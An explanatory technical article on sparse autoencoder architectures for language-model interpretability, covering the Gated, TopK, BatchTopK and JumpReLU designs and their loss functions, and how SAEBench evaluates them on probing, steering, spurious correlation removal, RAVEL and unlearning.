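# Do newer sparse autoencoder architectures improve probing, steering and other interventions?

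## What a sparse autoencoder does and what would count as a gain

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can interpret. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Two papers from autumn 2023 set off much of the later work. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) both reported that the parts an SAE finds are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons.

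Researchers have since proposed new designs, including the Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. They have mostly judged these by how faithfully they reproduce the model's activity while using few parts at a time. But people often use SAEs for other purposes, such as detecting a concept inside the model or changing what the model writes, and a design that reproduces activity better may not be better for those.

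### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. The list at any given point is called an activation. The residual stream is the running version of this list that the model carries from the first layer to the last. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back. Within a layer, the attention part moves information between tokens, and then the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's activation separately. Researchers train SAEs on the residual stream or on the output of either part.

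The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. One neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular pattern across all the numbers. These directions overlap, which does little harm when only a few concepts are present on each token. If the hypothesis holds, it should be possible to recover the directions by searching for a large set that can rebuild each activation using only a few directions at a time.

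### The original design

The original SAE carries out this search with a single hidden layer, whose units are the latents. Given an activation $\mathbf{x}$, an encoder computes a value for every latent, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those values:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

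Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that one latent reads. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a latent is either off or has some positive strength $f_i$. Each column $\mathbf{d}_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent writes, and the output is the sum of these directions, weighted by strength, plus a constant $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. Cunningham and colleagues used a variant that uses one matrix for encoding and decoding, so each latent reads and writes the same direction.

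Training adjusts the matrices to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The L1 term penalises the sum of the strengths of all the latents, so training favours keeping few of them active, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number is not a differentiable function, so gradient-based training cannot use it, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They also hold every column of the decoder at length one. Without that constraint, training could reduce the penalty without changing the output by shrinking all the latent values and lengthening the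 decoder columns to match.

This loss doesn't depend on concepts, labels or the model's later output. People work out what a latent stands for after training, by looking at the text that activates it. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active.

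An SAE's dictionary width is its number of latents. The same team trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on an MLP layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

### L0 and loss recovered

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working but found none that satisfied them. They relied instead on several signals, including inspecting latents by hand. Later papers have mostly reported two numbers, one for sparsity and one for fidelity.

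The sparsity number is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. A low L0 means a sparse description. For fidelity, some papers report the squared error of the reconstruction. Others report loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still works when its activations pass through the SAE. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The language model processes the same text three times: once normally, once with the activation at the chosen layer replaced by zeros, and once with the activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. Each run gives a cross-entropy (CE), which is the average penalty for assigning low probability to the token that really came next. Then

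$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{SAE}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a cross-entropy of 3.107 for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, which rises by 0.089 to 3.196 when an SAE's reconstructions replace the activations. Suppose that replacing the activations with zeros would raise the cross-entropy to 12. Loss recovered is then (12 − 3.196) / (12 − 3.107), or 99.0%. An SAE that raised the cross-entropy by twice as much would still score 98.0%.

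The loss-recovered scale is very compressed at the top because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues made this complaint about their own results and preferred to report performance in terms of pretraining compute. Their largest SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with that SAE spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

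### Probing, steering and targeted intervention

The tasks on which researchers have tested SAEs fall into three families.

Probing means training a simple classifier to detect a concept from a model's activations, for instance whether a headline ran on the front page. A dense linear probe uses every number in the raw activation, while a k-sparse probe uses only k latents of an SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) calculated each latent's mean value over the training examples with the concept and over those without it, then fitted a logistic regression on the k latents whose two means differed most. A good score with k = 1 means that a single latent lines up with the concept, whereas a good score with k = 128 means only that the information is present somewhere in those 128 latents.

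Probing papers often evaluate a probe by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random example with the concept than to a random example without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. AUC does not depend on the threshold for deciding that an example has the concept.

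Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations as it runs. The simplest way is to add a direction, multiplied by some strength, to the activation at one layer. With an SAE one can instead clamp a latent, which means fixing it at a chosen value $\alpha$ whatever the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the standard recipe. They first compute the reconstruction error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the part of the activation that the SAE misses. Then they set the latent to $\alpha$, decode, and add $\mathbf{e}$ back so that the missing part is not lost. Because the decoder is linear, nearly everything cancels and the new activation is

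$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Clamping therefore adds the latent's direction, scaled by an amount that depends on how active the latent already was. The reconstruction error no longer appears in the formula, so a newer SAE that reconstructs activations better gives a better edit only if it also has a better direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ or a more accurate reading of $f_i$.

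Steering evaluations need to measure side effects, because steering any model strongly enough makes it produce incoherent text about the chosen topic. AxBench, a steering benchmark (Wu et al., 2025), uses GPT-4o to rate each steered text from 0 to 2 on fluency, whether it follows the instruction and whether it contains the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

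A targeted intervention should remove or swap one concept without changing the others. In an early test, Cunningham and colleagues gave the model a sentence about Alice handing a snack to Bob, copied in latent values from the same sentence with Vanessa in Bob's place, and counted how many latents they had to copy before the model's predictions matched those for Vanessa. A stricter test is RAVEL, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapted for SAEs in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing designs. In one RAVEL case, the experimenter moves latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there.

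Other interventions only remove concepts. In spurious correlation removal, the experimenter trains a classifier on male professors and female nurses, so that it picks up gender along with profession. Setting the gender latents to zero should then make it more accurate about profession on a balanced set of people. Unlearning tests use negative values instead of zero. The experimenter finds latents that fire on hazardous biology text, clamps them below zero whenever they fire, and checks that the model gets worse at biology questions but stays good at unrelated ones. Karvonen and colleagues regard setting latents to zero as the harder test of whether a dictionary isolates a concept. Pushing a few important latents can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many, whereas zeroing removes the concept completely only if the experimenter has found every latent that carries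 it.

The benchmark adds the reconstruction error back for spurious correlation removal but leaves it out for RAVEL, where including it often lowered the score by about 0.02.

### The baselines

Each of these tasks can also be done without an SAE. For probing, the natural baseline is a classifier trained on the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues used five kinds, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

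The difference of class means takes even less compute. It is the average activation over examples with the concept minus the average over examples without it. The resulting direction can be used for probing, by measuring how far a new activation points along it, and for steering, by adding it to the model's activations.

Prompting and LoRA are two further alternatives to steering. Prompting means asking the model for the desired output. In AxBench, another language model writes an instruction to work a given concept into every answer, and the experimenter puts it before the user's request. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of finetuning that takes little compute. It leaves the model's original weights frozen and trains a pair of small matrices whose product is added to them. Jørgensen and Hansen note that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these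 models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to study the model's internals, but it matters less if the aim is only to change the output.

An SAE is trained without labels, but a k-sparse probe on its latents uses labels both to pick the latents and to fit the classifier. A fair comparison therefore gives the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe the same labelled examples.

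### Three different claims

When a paper presents an improved SAE, the improvement can mean any of these:

1. The new design beats an older SAE on a proxy, such as loss recovered at a given L0.
2. The new design beats an older SAE on a task, such as probing with the same number of latents.
3. The new design beats the methods that use no SAE on that task.

A better proxy score does not establish either of the claims about tasks. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both illustrate this with an imaginary SAE with unlimited width and an L0 of 1. It has a separate latent for every direction in which an activation could point. Whatever the text, exactly one latent fires, and its direction times its strength equals the activation. The reconstruction is perfect and no working SAE could be sparser, so the imaginary SAE beats every real design on the proxy.

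It is also useless, because it is a lookup table. Gao and colleagues call such an SAE "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Two sentences about dogs produce slightly different activations, so they switch on two unrelated latents, and no latent stands for dogs. A k-sparse probe would fail, because the latents it picked from the training examples would almost never fire on new ones. Steering with a latent would add the whole activation of some other piece of text, including its grammar, topic and tone. Removing a latent would delete everything the model had computed at that point.

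A weaker form of the problem affects real SAEs, whose width is limited. As Gao and colleagues also observe, a wider dictionary makes a low reconstruction error easier to reach, so it is unfair to compare dictionaries of different widths by their errors. The proxy still has some value, because if an SAE discards the part of an activation that carries a concept, no choice of latents can recover it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient, and they found that improving it did not reliably improve results on tasks.

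A newer SAE may beat an older one on a task while both lose to logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the two comparisons separately for probing. Newer designs did slightly better than older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and SAE probes had no consistent advantage over the baselines.

A gain can also come from how latents are chosen and used rather than from the SAE's design. Jørgensen and Hansen took existing SAEs, chose and labelled the latents in a new way, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent and its label, where Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all. This brought steering on AxBench close to the level of LoRA, though still below prompting. A comparison between two designs therefore needs to use the same method of picking latents and setting their strength for both. It also needs to cover a range of L0 values,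 because many task scores rise or fall with sparsity whatever the design.

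## Changing how latents switch on, from Gated to TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty in the original SAE grows with the strength of every active latent, although sparsity depends only on how many latents are active. The penalty therefore pushes the SAE to underestimate how strongly its latents are active, an error known as shrinkage. Four designs from 2024 (Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) address this by changing the rule for which latents are active, while keeping the original linear decoder.

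### Shrinkage

Take an SAE with a single latent whose correct value on some token is $x$. If the latent's direction has length one, training looks for the value $a$ that minimises

$$(a - x)^2 + \lambda a$$

The derivative, $2(a - x) + \lambda$, is zero at $a = x - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a latent that should have the value 10 gets 9.5, and one that should have the value 1 gets 0.5. If the correct value is below $\lambda/2$, the latent stays off. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the error but lets more latents stay active.

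Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage with a ratio $\gamma$, defined so that dividing an SAE's reconstructions by $\gamma$ gives the lowest squared error. An SAE without shrinkage has $\gamma = 1$. One of their original-design SAEs, trained on the residual stream of Gemma-7B, an open model, had an L0 of 10.4 and a $\gamma$ of 0.77, so its reconstructions would have been most accurate if they had been about 30% larger.

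### Gated SAEs

The original encoder uses one number both to decide whether a latent is active and to say how strongly. The Gated SAE calculates these separately:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{1}\left[W_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}} > 0\right] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}}\right)$$

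The left factor is the gate, which equals one for an active latent and zero for an inactive one. The right factor gives the strength, and $\odot$ multiplies the two latent by latent. Each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ times a learned positive number, so each latent still uses only one encoder direction. Sharing weights this way keeps the encoder small and gave slightly better results than using two independent matrices.

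The sparsity penalty can now act on the gate alone. However, the gate is a step function, which is flat everywhere except at the jump, so it gives training no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead penalise $\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{gate}}$, the gate's value before the step:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{gate}}) \rVert_1 + \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{gate}})) \rVert_2^2$$

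The penalty alone would close every gate, so the last term requires the gate values to reconstruct the activation too. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate values cannot distort the decoder's directions. Unfreezing that copy made reconstruction worse. The extra decoding step increases the compute per training update by 50%.

The team tested Gated SAEs on a one-layer model, on Pythia-2.8B and on Gemma-7B. To compensate for the Gated SAEs' extra compute, they gave the original-design SAEs 50% more latents. At many sites, the Gated SAEs still needed only half the L0 to recover the same loss, and their $\gamma$ was close to 1.

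The source of this gain within the SAE matters for steering. The researchers took a trained SAE of the original design, froze its directions and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the Gated SAE's gain, so most of the gain must have come from better encoder or decoder directions.

They then compared the decoders alone by replacing each encoder with a search for the few latents that best rebuild a given activation. The Gated decoders had only a small advantage, and the best original-design decoder was about as good as the best Gated one. Together, the two experiments suggest that Gated SAEs improved how latents are read more than they improved the directions that steering adds to the model. The researchers acknowledged that pruning weak activations from the original SAEs after training might close some of the gap.

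The Gated SAE paper has no probing or steering test. In its blinded study, raters judged 342 latents on a scale of 0 (not interpretable), 1 (maybe interpretable) and 2 (interpretable). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average than latents from the older architecture, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that Gated latents were at least comparable to the older ones, but not that they were better.

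### TopK and BatchTopK SAEs

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether. They used a rule that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $k$ is the SAE's L0 and is unrelated to the $k$ of a k-sparse probe. Researchers can set this L0 directly, whereas with an L1 penalty they have to try several values of $\lambda$ to get the L0 they want.

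To check for shrinkage, the team kept the same latents active on each token and searched for the values that gave the lowest error. For ReLU SAEs, the best values were higher on average than the encoder's own. TopK SAEs showed no such bias. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, which agrees with the Gated experiment.

TopK training can also produce dead latents, which stop firing and so stop learning. Without precautions, up to 90% of latents died. To reduce this, the team started each latent with the same encoder and decoder direction, and added a small loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the rest of the SAE missed. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead even in their largest SAE.

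On GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents had lower reconstruction error than ReLU SAEs at the same L0 and about the same error as Gated SAEs. TopK's lead over ReLU grew with dictionary width. Its advantage was larger on next-token prediction, measured with the SAEs spliced into the language model, than on squared error.

Gao and colleagues were the only one of the four teams to include a probing test. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, including sentiment, language and people's occupations. For each task they fitted a separate one-variable logistic regression to every latent and recorded the lowest loss:

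$$\min_{i, w, b}\; -\mathbb{E}\left[y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1 - y) \log\left(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)\right)\right]$$

where $y$ is the label, $z_i$ is the latent's value and $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. TopK SAEs generally scored better than ReLU SAEs. Scores rose with $k$ at first and then fell.

This is weak evidence that TopK helps with probing. Gao and colleagues called the metric "quite noisy" and noted that it relies on strong assumptions about which concepts a model should represent. The test also uses each latent's pre-activation $z_i$, its value before the TopK rule applies, so it shows whether training with TopK produced better reading directions but not whether the latents fire on the right tokens. The baseline without an SAE used single entries of the residual stream, and both kinds of SAE beat it easily. If concepts are directions spread across many entries,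 as the superposition hypothesis holds, a single entry is a much weaker baseline than a dense linear probe.

The researchers also used an automatic method to write a short token pattern meant to predict when each latent fires. The patterns caught more than 1.5 times as large a share of the true activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with slightly more false alarms. Removing one TopK latent from GPT-2 small had a fairly concentrated effect, equivalent to changing 10–14% of the possible output tokens, compared with 60% for removing one entry of the residual stream. Clamping a profanity latent to negative values significantly reduced profanity in the model's text, but the researchers did not compare this with other ways of reducing it.

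One limitation they named was that TopK forces every token to use exactly $k$ latents, however much or little information its activation holds. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch instead. In a batch of $n$ tokens, the SAE keeps the $n \times k$ largest values wherever they occur, so tokens average $k$ latents but can differ. After training, the latents on one token should not depend on which other tokens share its batch. The SAE therefore switches to a fixed threshold, which is the smallest surviving value in a batch, averaged over many batches:

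$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{X}}\left[\min\{z_{i,j}(\mathbf{X}) \mid z_{i,j}(\mathbf{X}) > 0\}\right]$$

In BatchTopK SAEs, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. These SAEs had lower reconstruction error than TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with L0 set to 16, 32 or 64. Bussmann and colleagues ran no probing, steering or interpretability tests, but they expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are so similar. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still used BatchTopK for all its SAEs.

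### JumpReLU SAEs

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give every latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. A pre-activation $z$ below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = z\,H(z - \theta)$$

$H$ is the step function that equals one for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. A Gated SAE with shared encoder directions computes the same kind of function, so the main difference between the two designs is in training. JumpReLU training penalises the number of active latents directly:

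$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$$

In the one-latent case, switching the latent on adds $\lambda$ to the loss whatever its strength, and leaving it off adds $x^2$ in reconstruction error. The loss is therefore lowest when the latent takes its full value $x$ whenever $x^2 > \lambda$ and is off otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the latent is off when $x$ is below 0.5 and accurate when $x$ is above 0.5.

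The difficulty is that this loss provides no gradient for the thresholds. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.5 and its pre-activations on a batch are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.4. Moving the threshold to 0.51 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over all possible text, however, some pre-activations will lie between 0.50 and 0.51, and raising the threshold turns the latent off on those tokens. The average loss therefore does change smoothly, and its gradient is

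$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i(\theta_i)\left(\mathbb{E}\left[G_i \mid z_i = \theta_i\right] - \lambda\right), \qquad G_i = 2\theta_i\, \mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ is the reconstruction error, $G_i$ is how much the squared error falls when the latent fires right at its threshold, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations there. Training lowers the threshold when $G_i$ is greater than $\lambda$, so that the latent fires more often, and raises it when $G_i$ is less than $\lambda$.

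Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this gradient from each batch using only the pre-activations that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. They do this with a straight-through estimator, which replaces the step's zero derivative with an artificial one that is nonzero inside the window. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. The sparsity penalty affects only the thresholds. The rest of the SAE learns only to reconstruct, as in TopK, so no penalty pushes the latents' strengths down.

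The researchers trained Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents at nine places in Gemma 2 9B, each on 8 billion tokens. At a given L0, replacing the model's activations with JumpReLU reconstructions harmed its predictions less than using Gated reconstructions, and as little as using TopK reconstructions or slightly less. They described JumpReLU as "a mild improvement" on existing methods, partly because it also takes less compute to train.

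The comparison with BatchTopK is less clear. Bussmann and colleagues found that on GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU and did less harm to the model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error at every L0 but did less harm to predictions only when L0 was 16. They also considered it an advantage that researchers can choose BatchTopK's L0 in advance. The JumpReLU paper had already described a modified penalty that trains towards a chosen L0, but did not use that penalty in its main experiments.

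*Jumping Ahead* tests interpretability in two ways but does not test probing or steering. Five people rated how interpretable 405 latents were, and their ratings did not differ much between the three designs. In the automated test, the language model Gemini Flash explained each latent and then predicted its activations from the explanation. Its predictions were slightly better for JumpReLU than for Gated latents, but scores varied far more within each design than between designs. The researchers said it was unclear whether such scores reflect how useful an SAE is, and called for tests on practical tasks.

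### The rules applied to two tokens

In this example, an SAE with five latents has pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1, −0.5) on token A and (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2, −0.1) on token B. The table lists the values that each rule keeps.

| Rule | Token A | Token B | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 4 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2 | 0.9, 0.8 | 2 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 3.0, 1.2 | 0.9, 0.8 | 2 |
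| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 2.5 |

ReLU keeps every positive value, including the 0.1 and 0.2, which may be interference from other concepts whose directions overlap with the latent's. A ReLU SAE could remove these weak values by lowering all its encoder biases by 0.4. The remaining values would be 2.6 and 0.8 on token A, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on token B. JumpReLU keeps the same latents, but here each latent's value is 0.4 too low.

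TopK drops the 0.7 on token B although it is almost as strong as the 0.8. BatchTopK keeps the same latents here because the four largest of the ten values are split evenly between the tokens. If the second value on token A were 0.6 instead of 1.2, BatchTopK would keep one latent on token A and three on token B. TopK would still keep two on each, including the 0.6 but not the 0.7. JumpReLU would keep both the 0.6 and the 0.7, since its threshold applies to each latent separately and the total can vary.

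### Latents that fire on many tokens

When Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU, they reported that, compared with Gated SAEs, both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens, especially at high L0. Latents that are active on so much of the text are often hard to interpret.

Such latents never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 of 131,000 latents. But because each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, 80 of them would account for at least 8 of the latents active on an average token, so they matter more to someone reading the SAE's output on a text than their share of the dictionary suggests.

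In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced the problem to the L0 penalty. L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so the penalty depends only on the total. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents that each fire on 0.1%. If a frequent latent helps reconstruction, nothing in the loss discourages it. TopK has the same weakness because it also controls only the number of active latents.

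To fix this, they gave the JumpReLU penalty an extra term that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency. They set the frequency at which this term starts to dominate so that it would suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. The penalty on rarer latents stays roughly the same. They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and the new penalty removed most of the high-frequency latents without noticeably changing how often the others fired.

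Reconstruction at a given L0 became slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs. The JumpReLU paper had raised the possibility that JumpReLU reconstructs better than Gated only because it has high-frequency latents. In this experiment, most of the advantage remained without them.

Smith and colleagues argued that measures of interpretability should give more weight to latents that fire often. They imagined an SAE in which almost every latent stands for a specific pair of words, while a few uninterpretable latents do essentially all the reconstruction. This SAE would get an excellent score from a plain average over latents, but a poor one if each latent were weighted by how often it fires.

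In their experiment, the plain averages showed no clear pattern. On the weighted scores, SAEs with the new penalty tended to do better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, and the team summarised the penalty's effect as neutral to positive. Gated SAEs seemed to have the best weighted scores at low L0.

It is also uncertain whether high-frequency latents should be removed. Gao and colleagues examined the most frequent latents in their GPT-2 small SAEs and found recognisable meanings for several. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger later in the text. Another was active on about 20% and responded most strongly to repetitive sequences. Others seemed to be failures of training, such as pairs of latents that wrote nearly opposite directions and partly cancelled each other. A frequency penalty suppresses both kinds. Smith and colleagues added that the penalty might split one uninterpretable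 latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret. They had not tested the new SAEs on probing or steering, and did not claim that the penalty was an improvement overall.

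## Seven architectures compared on the same tasks

The papers that introduced the Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU designs contain one probing test between them, and each team chose its own models and training text. In March 2025, Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench, which includes eight metrics and a suite of SAEs in seven designs. They trained all the SAEs on the same text in the same order, so differences in their scores are more likely to come from their designs.

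### The suite and the metrics

The suite includes ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, p-annealing and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs. P-annealing keeps the ReLU encoder but gradually changes the L1 penalty during training so that it better approximates the number of active latents. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, each trained to reconstruct the activation on its own.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and six target L0 values from 20 to 640. That makes 7 × 3 × 2 × 6 = 252 SAEs, the total that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives for the suite. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. Only the TopK variants can match a target L0 exactly, and the actual values range from 20 to about 1,000.

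Two of the metrics, loss recovered and automated interpretability, need no labelled concepts. In automated interpretability, the language model GPT-4o mini writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which of 14 further texts activate it. Sparse probing covers 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, and the main results use a single latent (k = 1). Feature absorption measures how much of a concept other latents represent in place of the concept's main latent. The remaining four metrics test interventions.

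### Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates a method called SHIFT, in which a person looks through an SAE's latents and switches off those that carry an unwanted signal. In the task with male professors and female nurses, the researchers find the gender latents by training a second classifier to predict gender and picking the latents that contribute most to its output. They set those latents to zero, decode, and test the biased classifier on the edited activations of a balanced set of people. The score is

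$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set before the edit, and $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards. $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession, without the bias.

Suppose the biased classifier has 65% accuracy, the edit raises this to 74%, and the unbiased classifier reaches 95%. The score is (0.74 − 0.65) / (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.30, so the edit closes 30% of the gap. If the chosen latents also carried information about profession, the edit might instead lower accuracy to 62%, for a score of −0.10.

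Real scores are in a similar range. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a score of 0.263 for zeroing 20 latents of a 65,000-latent SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. The benchmark averages over eight tasks of this kind. The unwanted signal is gender in the four tasks that use pairs of professions, and review sentiment in the four that use pairs of Amazon product categories.

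Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) does not need a biased dataset. For five professions, the researchers train five classifiers that each recognise one profession. They zero the latents that contribute most to one classifier and see how much accuracy all five lose. If $A_j$ is the original accuracy of classifier $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after zeroing the latents chosen for profession $i$, the score is

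$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i = j}\left(A_j - A_{i,j}\right) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\left(A_j - A_{i,j}\right)$$

The formula printed by Karvonen and colleagues reverses both subtractions, which would give a good SAE a negative score, but their published scores are positive. If zeroing the accountant latents lowers the accuracy of the accountant classifier by 5 percentage points and that of the other classifiers by 1 point on average, accountants contribute 0.04. Chanin measured an average of 0.045 for the same Gemma Scope SAE with 20 latents zeroed.

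The main results for both metrics also use 20 latents, few enough for a person to inspect. Neither metric involves running the language model after the edit. A high score therefore shows that a classifier gives different answers on the edited activation, but not whether the model would write different text.

### RAVEL and unlearning

RAVEL does test the model's own output. It covers cities, with their country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates, with their country of birth, field and gender. Karvonen and colleagues keep the 500 names and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate. They then train a mask that selects which latents' values to copy from one name to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". When a name has several tokens, they edit only the last one.

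The mask learns from 7,000 labelled examples, half of which reward changing the intended attribute and half of which reward leaving the others alone. Another 3,000 examples measure how often the edit changes the intended attribute (the cause score) and how often the other attributes stay the same (the isolation score). The disentanglement score is the average of the two. The 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.676 on cause and 0.736 on isolation, for a disentanglement score of 0.706.

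The unlearning test uses WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The researchers discard latents that fire too often on Wikipedia text, keep the 10 or 20 that fire most often on hazardous biology text, and clamp those to a negative value. They try 16 settings, combining two cut-offs for how often a latent can fire on Wikipedia text, the two latent counts and four clamp values.

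For each setting, they measure the model's accuracy on WMDP-bio and on unrelated questions about history, geography, computer science and human ageing. They include only questions that the unedited model gets right under every ordering of the answers. They report the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the settings that keep accuracy on the unrelated questions above 99%. Taking the best of 16 settings makes unlearning look more effective than it would if they had chosen one setting in advance.

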